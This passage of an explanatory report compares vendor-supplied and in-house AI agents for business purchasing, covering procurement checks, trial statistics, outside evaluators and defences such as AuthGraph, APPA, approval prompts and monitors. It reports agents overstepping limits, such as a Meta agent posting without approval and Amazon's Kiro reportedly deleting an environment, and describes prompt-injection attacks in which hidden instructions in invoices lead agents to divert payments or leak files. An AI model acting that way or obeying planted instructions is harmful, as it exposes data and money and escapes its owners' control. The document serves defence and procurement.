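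The in-house agent has the advantage here only if its programmers logged enough information. If they logged the account change but not the text the model received, the manufacturer knows no more than the vendor's customer does, and it has no vendor to ask. With either agent, the first warning may come when the real supplier asks where its money is. A phone call to the supplier before the change would have prevented the loss in both cases.

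### In-house failures at Meta and Amazon

Control over every part of an agent doesn't prevent accidents. In March 2026, The Information described an accident at Meta, based on internal messages and an incident report. A software engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was meant only for the engineer, according to a Verge report relayed in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026).

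An employee at Meta followed incorrect advice from an AI agent, which let staff without authorisation see sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. An employee told The Information that other security problems had added to the severity, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026).

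Meta's spokesperson replied that the agent had only answered a question, that the answer was labeled as a bot's, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had checked further. This fairly describes how the data became exposed. But the agent exceeded its authority by posting, and the post gave wrong advice to someone who could act on it.

Amazon has disputed press accounts of two sets of outages, the first being the 13-hour AWS outage of December 2025. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

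Amazon replied publicly that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. It blamed misconfigured access controls and said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Amazon also sells Kiro, its in-house agent, to other companies, which therefore use it as a vendor agent.

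The second set of outages hit Amazon's shopping website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a months-long pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. CNBC reported a note in which a senior executive acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

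Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the advice. Its other explanation, that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have, is more convincing, because that would have been a problem even if the engineer had read the old wiki directly.

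Amazon controlled the wiki, the systems and the engineer's access, and no attacker was involved. A vendor's agent reading the same wiki could have given the same bad advice. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had been pressing its engineers to use AI tools, so in-house teams can also have conflicting interests.

These failures became public because reporters obtained internal documents or spoke to staff. A vendor that loses customers' data usually has to tell them, but a company whose own agent breaks something internal can often keep quiet. Counting published incidents would therefore overstate the risk of vendor agents relative to in-house agents.

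### Breach statistics by source

Verizon's annual breach report is the best-known source on breaches through suppliers. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% the year before, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). The sample includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, and that the data come from police, incident response firms and other organisations that deal with breaches.

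The 48% figure covers all kinds of software, most of which has nothing to do with agents, so it is not the share of breaches that building in-house would avoid. Verizon also defines third-party involvement broadly. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) explains that the previous edition included flaws in vendors' software. By that definition, a break-in through an unpatched firewall would count even if the thief then stole data from an in-house agent.

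IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that 13% of organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application that led to a breach. Vendors' products were the source in 48% of these cases (29% were online services and 19% were products on the buyer's premises). Open-source AI and models trained in-house accounted for 26% each.

These shares say little about risk without a count of how many companies use each type. Imagine 1,000 AI systems that had 100 incidents among them, divided as IBM found:

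| Share of the 1,000 systems from vendors | Incidents per 100 vendor systems | Incidents per 100 other systems |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 26 |
| 50% | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 24 | 6.5 |

The same incidents could make vendor systems look four times safer or nearly four times riskier. The shares also come from small numbers of organisations. If the 2025 sample was about as big as the following year's, which had 602 organisations, 13% would be about 78 organisations, and the gap between 29% and 19% of those would be about eight.

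IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) comes nearest to a direct comparison. It reports similar incident rates for open-source and third-party vendor deployments but doesn't give the rates. IBM concludes that managing AI well matters more than whether a company builds or buys it. This is plausible, but IBM sells security products for managing AI. The report's categories also don't match the choice between building and buying, because a vendor can build its agent on an open-source model and a company can build its own agent on a vendor's model. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, interprets the same result as a comparison of open-source and proprietary models.

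Every organisation in IBM's sample had suffered a breach of some kind. If one type of agent made breaches less likely, the companies it protected would be missing from the data.

IBM's figures on access controls are more informative. Of the organisations with an AI-related incident in 2026, 92% lacked proper access controls for their AI. Across the whole sample, 40% reported using such controls, so about 60% did not. The two questions may not match exactly, and organisations tend to judge their controls more harshly after a breach. The gap is still consistent with the Uber case, where narrow access kept the thief out of every system except one storage area.

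Comparing vendor agents with in-house ones leaves out tools that employees adopt without permission. Baker Donelson reports that incidents involving these tools rose from 20% to 43% in IBM's survey, while breaches of AI systems rose from 13% to 21%. Staff could connect an agent themselves, as happened at Vercel, while their company is still deciding whether to buy or build one.

### What a fair comparison would need

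A useful study would count the vendor agents and in-house agents in use, including those that never caused trouble. It would record what each agent could read and change, because a purchasing agent with payment rights is more dangerous than a meeting assistant, regardless of who built it. It would use the same definition of an incident for every company and collect in-house failures confidentially, since companies seldom publish them. Insurers could gather much of this information when they sell cyber insurance.

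The study would also have to be much larger than IBM's, which covers 602 companies in total. If 2% of companies with one type of agent had a serious incident each year, compared with 3% for the other type, the study would need about 3,800 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give vendor-supplied and in-house agents the same purchasing task, the same permissions and the same hostile invoices, then record how often each type failed and how long its owner took to find the cause. They would need in-house agents from many companies, because quality could vary widely between teams. Running some of the agents on the same model would help separate the effect of the model from that of the code around it.

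## What can a buyer check before signing?

The pump manufacturer can't learn from any published study whether a particular vendor's agent is safe, so it has to judge from what the vendor will show it and what it can test itself. Purchasing departments usually check software with a questionnaire, a security audit report, a penetration test and a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the software's components. All four are worth having for an agent, but they mostly cover the vendor's company and code, and give a buyer little idea of what the model will do with an invoice.

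### What the usual checks reveal

A questionnaire asks the vendor about its security, including who can see customers' data, where it stores access tokens and which other companies it uses. For an agent, the most useful answers are often the names of the model provider and other fourth parties, which a buyer may have no other way to learn. But the buyer has only the vendor's word that the answers are true. Fireworks had promised Notion by contract that it would not retain Notion's data, and attackers still took Notion users' transcripts from Fireworks. Forrester's *Unveiling AI Risks In The Software Supply Chain* advises buyers to ask for verifiable evidence before the purchase. It also advises raising AI with existing vendors straight away instead of waiting for the contract renewal, which matters because so many agents arrive as new features in software the buyer already uses.

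A SOC 2 report is a security audit in which outside accountants examine a vendor's controls, such as whether staff lose their access when they leave. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Either could expose careless handling of credentials, which contributed to several of the breaches at vendors. But the auditor doesn't test how the agent responds to hostile input, such as an invoice containing malicious instructions. The report also covers only specific systems and dates, so it may leave out an agent the vendor launched last month, and it can exclude the vendor's suppliers, including the model provider. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, deals with AI directly, but certification covers how a company manages AI, not how any one product behaves.

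In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the product. They are good at finding ordinary software flaws, like the secret that ServiceNow shared among all its customers, but they can underrate a flaw if they ignore the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a user's behalf. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A buyer should check whether the penetration test report includes attacks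 made through the material the agent reads.

An SBOM (software bill of materials) lists packages and their versions in a format that other software can search. When criminals published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a buyer with current SBOMs could quickly have found which of its products contained those versions, instead of asking each vendor and waiting. However, a malicious package appears in the list under its usual name, so the list only helps once somebody has discovered the tampering.

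### What an SBOM for an agent would list

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) lists only code, but much of an agent's behaviour comes from elsewhere. An SBOM extended to AI would need at least four more kinds of entry.

| Entry | What the vendor would list | What the buyer still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, the company that hosts it, any fine-tuning by the vendor | How the model behaves, or whether it has a backdoor |
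| Connectors | Each connector's maker and version, and the systems it reaches | What the maker does with data passing through |
| Skills | Publisher, version and a digital fingerprint of the text | Whether an instruction in the text is harmful |
| Data sources | Fine-tuning data, reference data the agent searches, stored memory | Whether someone has planted false entries |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file. The code changes if anyone edits even one word of a skill. A buyer who compares this month's list with last month's would therefore see an altered skill, a new connector or a different model, each of which is a reason to test the agent again.

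The model entry is the hardest to rely on. A vendor that uses a hosted model never receives the model, so it can't fingerprint it and can list only the version name the provider gives. Providers have also become less open about what goes into their models, which leaves vendors with less information to pass on to buyers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much these companies disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 and then dropped to 40 in 2025. Training data was one of the major gaps.

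### Are one-time checks obsolete?

Security experts disagree about how useful a software bill of materials (SBOM) is for checking an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend using two SBOM guides from CISA, the US cyber security agency, when buying agents. In SupplyChainBrain, Deb Banerjee argues that SBOMs and similar one-time checks become obsolete once autonomous agents arrive. Banerjee writes that an SBOM can identify code libraries but can't show how an agent will react to a poisoned invoice. The agent's behaviour varies and changes, so the buyer has to keep monitoring it.

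Banerjee has a commercial interest in this conclusion as co-founder and chief technology officer of Anvilogic, which sells software for detecting threats. The article ends by recommending security agents that watch the other agents, backed by a large data store. The point about behaviour is still correct. A perfect parts list for Microsoft 365 Copilot would not have revealed EchoLeak, because every part was genuine.

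An SBOM, the list of a product's software components, is still useful because it helps a buyer find out whether the product contains a component that has turned out to be dangerous. The worms of 2026 made that more urgent. Forrester recommends checking the list against newly disclosed flaws for as long as the buyer uses the product, so that the buyer can install the vendor's fix quickly or restrict the product until there is one.

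The Five Eyes agencies don't treat an SBOM as enough either. They also call for continuous monitoring and regular simulated attacks, and warn that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The two views are therefore mostly compatible but differ on where to spend effort. A small company gets nothing from collecting SBOMs if it never compares them with new warnings. It might do better to have the vendor promise to say, within a day or two, whether a newly compromised package affects the product.

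### What a trial can prove

A buyer can learn how the agent behaves by testing it, preferably on a copy of the buyer's systems where no order is real. Suppose the pump manufacturer runs 300 past invoices through the agent and finds no mistakes. The agent could still have a failure rate that the manufacturer would find unacceptable.

If the agent fails on a proportion *p* of invoices, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% failure rate would therefore produce 300 clean results in a row about 5% of the time. By convention, statisticians rule out only failure rates that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, and they call this 95% confidence. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/*n*, known as the "rule of three". After 300 clean results the limit is 1%, so an agent that handles 2,000 invoices a month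 could still fail on about 20 of them.

| Clean trials | The true failure rate could still be | Failures a month at 2,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate may be much lower. But if the agent had failed on even one of the 300 invoices, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or some 30 failures a month. The manufacturer could tolerate 20 misread delivery dates a month, but not 20 payments to the wrong account. To lower the limit to one failure a month, it would need 6,000 trials without a failure, which is three months' worth of invoices.

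The rule also works only if the trials are independent and resemble the real work. If the 300 invoices came from only ten suppliers, and the agent always handles each supplier's layout the same way, the manufacturer has in effect run ten trials. The agent could then be failing on as many as a quarter of all suppliers' layouts.

The guarantee doesn't hold against attackers, because instead of sending typical invoices they look for the rare one that works and send it again. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, even without learning from failure. Attackers can also learn from failure, as the one in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email tests did. A buyer's trial should therefore include hostile documents written by someone who can see how the agent responds and try again.

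The guarantee also no longer holds if the vendor updates the agent without telling the manufacturer, because the 300 clean results apply only to the version the manufacturer tested. A buyer can reduce this problem by keeping the test invoices and rerunning them every month and after any change the vendor announces.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. A short trial can miss problems that appear only in long use, and even an experienced developer's tests can miss them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long-running tasks. When staff began using it internally, it failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

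A buyer can be much surer of limits that don't depend on the model. If the agent's token doesn't permit it to edit suppliers' bank details, the finance system should refuse every attempt, whatever the agent has read. The buyer can confirm that the permission is off by trying a few edits with that token during the trial. The buyer learns more about the risk of a diverted payment from this test than from thousands of clean invoices.

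### What vendors disclose

Vendors may have run the large, hostile tests that a customer can't afford, but most don't publish the results. Staufer and colleagues searched for safety information on the 30 products in the latest AI Agent Index, which covers the period up to 31 December 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the products and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a published report on a system's abilities, risks and tests) that covered the agent and not just its model. All four come from companies that train their own models.

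Products for businesses had the least public safety information. The researchers looked for eight kinds of information on each product, such as guardrails, risk evaluations and known incidents. They found nothing in 66% of cases for the 13 enterprise platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. Seven of the 13 have documented guardrails that a customer can set up, but no documented way to isolate the agent if it misbehaves. For many of the enterprise platforms, the researchers couldn't tell whether customers can monitor what an agent does on each run.

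Vendors of business software tend to treat safety as compliance and data security. Twenty-five of the 30 products document a compliance standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, so a buyer who asks about safety will usually receive a certificate, which is very weak evidence of how an agent behaves.

A vendor may have run the tests without publishing the results. The researchers used only public sources and correspondence with the companies, so they could have missed reports that vendors show only to customers. But they gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes disclosure as "dangerously lagging". Eighteen of the products did have a bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws, which gives outsiders a reason to look for them. The figures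 are almost a year old, so a buyer should ask the vendor for current information.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Model providers have recently started to let outsiders examine their work much more closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started to get employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

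OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* covers the work of METR and Goodfire.

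| Evaluator | Host | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, and its safety practices |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
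| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training |

Critics say OpenAI's arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't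 look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The criticism about access seems fair, but these assessors will still see far more than any agent vendor or its customers can.

Even with perfect access, the evaluators' findings would not certify a vendor's product. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's announcement that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". The pump manufacturer's agent may run on a different version, which the vendor may have fine-tuned. The vendor has also added its own instructions, connectors, memory and permissions. Leon Staufer says in a press release reposted by Mr Branding (2026) that behaviour critical to safety comes from these parts as well as from the model. Even if Apollo found no sign that a model works against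 OpenAI, a supplier could still use an email to get the vendor's agent to reveal prices.

A buyer can infer more about an agent from an unfavourable report on its underlying model than from a favourable one. If METR reported that a model often uses credentials it happens to find, a buyer should expect the same from agents built on that model until the vendor shows that its safeguards prevent it. A favourable report doesn't establish that an agent is safe, because the vendor may have added weaknesses. The CAISI test of ChatGPT Agent is closer to what a buyer needs, since the testers attacked a finished product.

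### Questions that could change the decision

The pump manufacturer would do better to ask a few questions and decide in advance what it will do about a bad answer to each. A long questionnaire can produce hundreds of answers that make no difference to the purchase.

1. Can we switch off the agent's power to place orders, approve payments and edit supplier records, each separately? If not, choose another product for purchasing.
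2. Which model and version does the agent run on, and will you tell us before you change it? Without notice, treat every test result as temporary and keep the agent to tasks where mistakes are cheap to fix.
3. Which companies receive our data, and how long does each keep it? If the vendor can't name them all, keep contracts and price lists away from the agent.
4. Has someone with no financial stake in your company attacked this product, using hostile documents and repeated attempts? If there is no report to read, and the vendor won't allow a test either, assume that such attacks work.
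5. Can we cancel the agent's tokens ourselves, at night, without calling you? If not, a breach at the vendor could continue until its staff respond.
6. Can we see what the agent read before each action, and correct what it has stored in memory? If not, the company may never find out why a payment went astray, so the agent shouldn't handle anything that leads to one.

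## What limits the damage once the agent is running?

A buyer usually can't stop a program that runs on its vendor's computers, but it can limit what the program can access. The pump manufacturer decides which permissions to grant, which mailboxes and records to expose, how long to keep its own logs and when to cancel the agent's token. These limits still apply when a deceptive email has manipulated the model.

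Only the vendor can fix a flaw in the agent, filter text before the model reads it, or delete data that the agent has copied to the vendor's machines. The vendor also holds the step-by-step record of what the agent read and did. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, points out that the buyer still has the logs of its own login, cloud and business systems. Those logs show what the agent did in the buyer's systems, and the agent can't rewrite them without write access.

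The buyer needs to keep its logs for months. TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach by its agents, and that Google took about four months to confirm one by Gemini. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had little left to check by the time Google confirmed the breach.

### The main controls and their costs

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open | Main cost |
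|---|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Confusion over which agent acted | Misuse of that agent's own access | More accounts to review and retire |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | How long and how widely a thief can use a stolen token | Theft of the credential that renews the token | Tasks that fail when a token expires or lacks a permission |
| Read access split from write access | Orders triggered directly by hostile text | Leaks of whatever the reading agent can see | A handoff to build and maintain |
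| Human approval | Costly or irreversible mistakes that the approver notices | Mistakes the approver misses | Delay and attention |
| Isolation | Spread to other systems | Harm inside the permitted area | Configuring every new connection |
| Rollback | Lasting damage to the buyer's own records | Emails, orders and payments that have already gone out | Backups, practice and waiting periods |
| Automatic shut-off | Harm that repeats at machine speed | The first few harmful actions | Interrupted work |

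Separate identities matter most when something goes wrong. If the manufacturer's ordering agent and invoice agent share an account, investigators can't tell from the log which of them changed a record, and cancelling the account stops both. SC Media's *An identity security crisis looms in the age of agentic AI*, a 2025 commentary, says companies made this mistake with earlier office automation, often running groups of bots on one employee's credentials. American firms don't have a finished official guide yet. The NCCoE, the US government centre working on one, is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

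The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend giving agents credentials that expire when a job is complete, and granting extra rights only when the agent needs them. A stolen token would then become useless within minutes or hours. This doesn't help if the thief also takes the refresh token, which is why Salesloft had to cancel refresh tokens too.

The manufacturer could separate reading from writing by having one agent read supplier emails and pass only an order number, a date and a quantity to a second agent, which has ordering rights. The second agent would never see the emails, so instructions hidden in them could not reach it. A false delivery date still could, and the reading agent could still leak what it sees. Cursor's stolen key gave only read access, but the attacker used what it exposed to gain much more access.

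Isolating an agent takes ongoing work because people keep wanting it to do more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed environment, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. A buyer can't sandbox a vendor-hosted agent, but can give it a dedicated mailbox and a copy of the stock records instead of a connection to the whole finance system.

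Rollback restores the buyer's own records but can't recall an order from a supplier. A waiting period can make some actions of this kind reversible. The manufacturer could hold every change of bank details for two days, much as Railway now delays deletions, and hold routine orders for an hour before sending them. Urgent orders would need to go out faster, and a person would have to approve them.

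### Why people approve dangerous actions

Human approval is the most familiar of these controls, but people get worse at it with repetition. The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with an agent that asked for their permission. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces most of these requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

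The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a purchasing manager approving a real payment. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. But its real users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, so the habit extends beyond the experiment. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may be more careful when they are asked less often and about something they can judge.

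Other evidence is consistent with this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of permission requests, and only three read the requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval.

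*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from simulations that asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining requests are the ones that matter. For the pump manufacturer, those would be new suppliers, changed bank details, contracts and unusually large orders. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro built a filter along these lines for coding agents, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person.

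People are still needed when an agent runs in auto mode. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for permission, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What an approver needs to see

Some harmful requests look harmless even to a careful reader. Suppose a manager tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the full invoices.

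Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, in settings that included procurement.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
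| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The summary's benefit over the plain log is uncertain, because the adjusted difference could plausibly be anything from 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. Showing more evidence has a much clearer benefit, but it adds about 17 seconds to each decision, or 28 minutes a day for someone who makes 100 decisions.

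A request to change a supplier's bank account should show the old number, the new number, the document the new one came from and whether anyone has phoned the supplier. But even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests, so human approval shouldn't be the only protection for payments.

### Tracing where an action's details came from

Software can do some of this checking before a person sees the request. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, describe a system called AuthGraph that compares what an agent does with what its user asked for:

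1. A planning model sees only the user's request and the list of available tools. It writes down the expected steps and the permitted source of each important detail. Outside text can't influence this plan because the planning model hasn't read any.
2. The agent does the task as usual, while another model records which information led to which decision.
3. A checker compares the two. It blocks tools that have no place in the task, and it looks for each detail in the original output of the permitted source.

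In one example, a user asks an agent to book a trip, and a hotel listing contains a fake flight code. The plan requires flight codes to come from the flight search. The checker doesn't find the code there, so it blocks the booking. For a payment, the plan could require the account number to come from the supplier master record, and the checker would block a number that appeared only in an invoice.

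The defence AuthGraph cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 40% to 1% when tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. When nobody was attacking it, the agent completed 76% of tasks, down from 79%. Each task took 1.87 times as long and used 4.23 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. A stricter defence, CaMeL, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 53% of the tasks. On AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, the agent completed none with CaMeL.

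AuthGraph can't help if an attacker has changed a permitted source, such as the supplier master record. It also doesn't cover users telling the agent to do whatever an email asks, which is close to a purchasing agent's job. The buyer would have to specify which kinds of email request the agent may act on, such as a new delivery date.

The attacks in AgentDojo are also getting old. In a later study, GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed none of them in 160 runs without any defence, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. AuthGraph's results therefore can't tell a buyer how much protection it would add to a newer model, or how well it would work against an attacker who keeps revising the text.

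### Restricting where information may flow

That later study is by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, who take a different approach. Their system labels every piece of information with the people allowed to read it and with how far to trust it. When an agent combines two pieces, the result gets the stricter label. If *R* is a set of permitted readers and *t* a level of trust, the combined label is

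(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂))

so only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result, and it is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. Suppose only the purchasing department may read the manufacturer's price records. Once the agent has read them, APPA blocks any email from that agent to a supplier, however the supplier's message was worded. The same rule makes ordinary work difficult. An agent that has read one untrusted email can no longer update the order system, because its label can only get stricter.

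APPA therefore offers ways to continue. A temporary copy of the agent can read the email and return only a few fixed fields, so the main agent never sees the rest. A person or a preset rule can also approve one exact action, and the approval doesn't carry over to the next. In a test with one model, removing the temporary copies cut the share of tasks completed from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the suggested ways to continue cut it to 35%. No attacks succeeded in any of these versions, so the benefit of these features was that the agent could complete more legitimate tasks.

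| Defence and test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Completed tasks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| AuthGraph on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40%, 1% | 79%, 76% |
| AuthGraph on AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39%, 2% | 53%, 51% |
| AuthGraph on AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52%, 2% | 50%, 37% |
| APPA on AgentThreatBench, three models | 33%, 0% | 90%, 71% |
| APPA on Bench-Corp, three models | 33%, 0% | 91%, 89% |

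The APPA rows pool results for three newer models, and half of those results come from runs in which the researchers encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions. The drop from 90% to 71% probably overstates the work lost, because about 40% of APPA's failures on that measure came from three tasks in which a correct answer lacked the exact phrase the scoring program required.

The absence of successful attacks in 1,320 runs is also less conclusive than it sounds. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the true attack success rate below about 0.2%. But the runs repeat only 44 different tasks, and counting each task once raises the limit to about 7%. Kravchenko and colleagues also designed Bench-Corp themselves, with the aim of exercising APPA's features.

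A vendor would have to build most of this into its agent. The basic checks can run in a gateway that passes the agent's requests to other systems, so a buyer with its own gateway could enforce some of the rules there. The temporary copies require control over what the model reads, which the buyer of a vendor-hosted agent doesn't have.

Restrictions on an agent's actions and data also do little to prevent bad judgement. A supplier could win an order by praising itself convincingly, without the agent doing anything forbidden. Qu and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier defences and found that none fully protected an agent against hostile instructions, improper data flows, biased decisions and malicious tools all at once.

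### Monitoring and false alarms

Some attacks will get past these defences, so a company also needs to notice unusual behaviour. Anomaly detection compares an agent's actions with its normal pattern and raises an alarm if, for example, it places far more orders than usual. It works poorly when an attacker keeps the agent's actions within that pattern. It can also raise false alarms during a parts shortage, when a purchasing agent needs to order differently.

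Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 action in 100,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. Out of 10 million actions, 100 would be hostile, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 legitimate actions, or roughly 100 false alarms for each true one.

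| Change to the example | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|
| None | About 100 |
| Catch every hostile action | About 100 |
| Wrongly flag 0.01% instead of 0.1% | About 10 |
| Monitor only the riskiest 1% of actions, if all the hostile ones are among them | About 1 |

Concentrating on risky actions affects this ratio far more than catching the last 1% of attacks, which makes almost no difference. Orders to new suppliers and changes to bank details deserve close monitoring, but stock queries usually don't.

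A hundred false alarms may still be worth checking if doing so catches one real attack that would have diverted $160,000. At ten minutes each, they would take about 17 hours. But it is difficult to keep reviewers alert when 99% of alarms are false, and they could easily start dismissing alarms the way the testers approved commands.

A second AI agent can do the first round of checking, which is roughly what Anthropic's auto mode does. Anthropic reports that the check stopped an agent inside the company from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. Apollo Research attacked an earlier version with synthetic cases, and the share of cases it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions, which a buyer would need to know for the calculation above.

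Another test provides little evidence that auto mode's check stops prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models running auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the check to prevent.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that ignores the agent's own account and tracks where each file came from, to avoid the mistake Anthropic's monitor made in the PyPI case. Their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

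### When shutting the agent off would stop the factory

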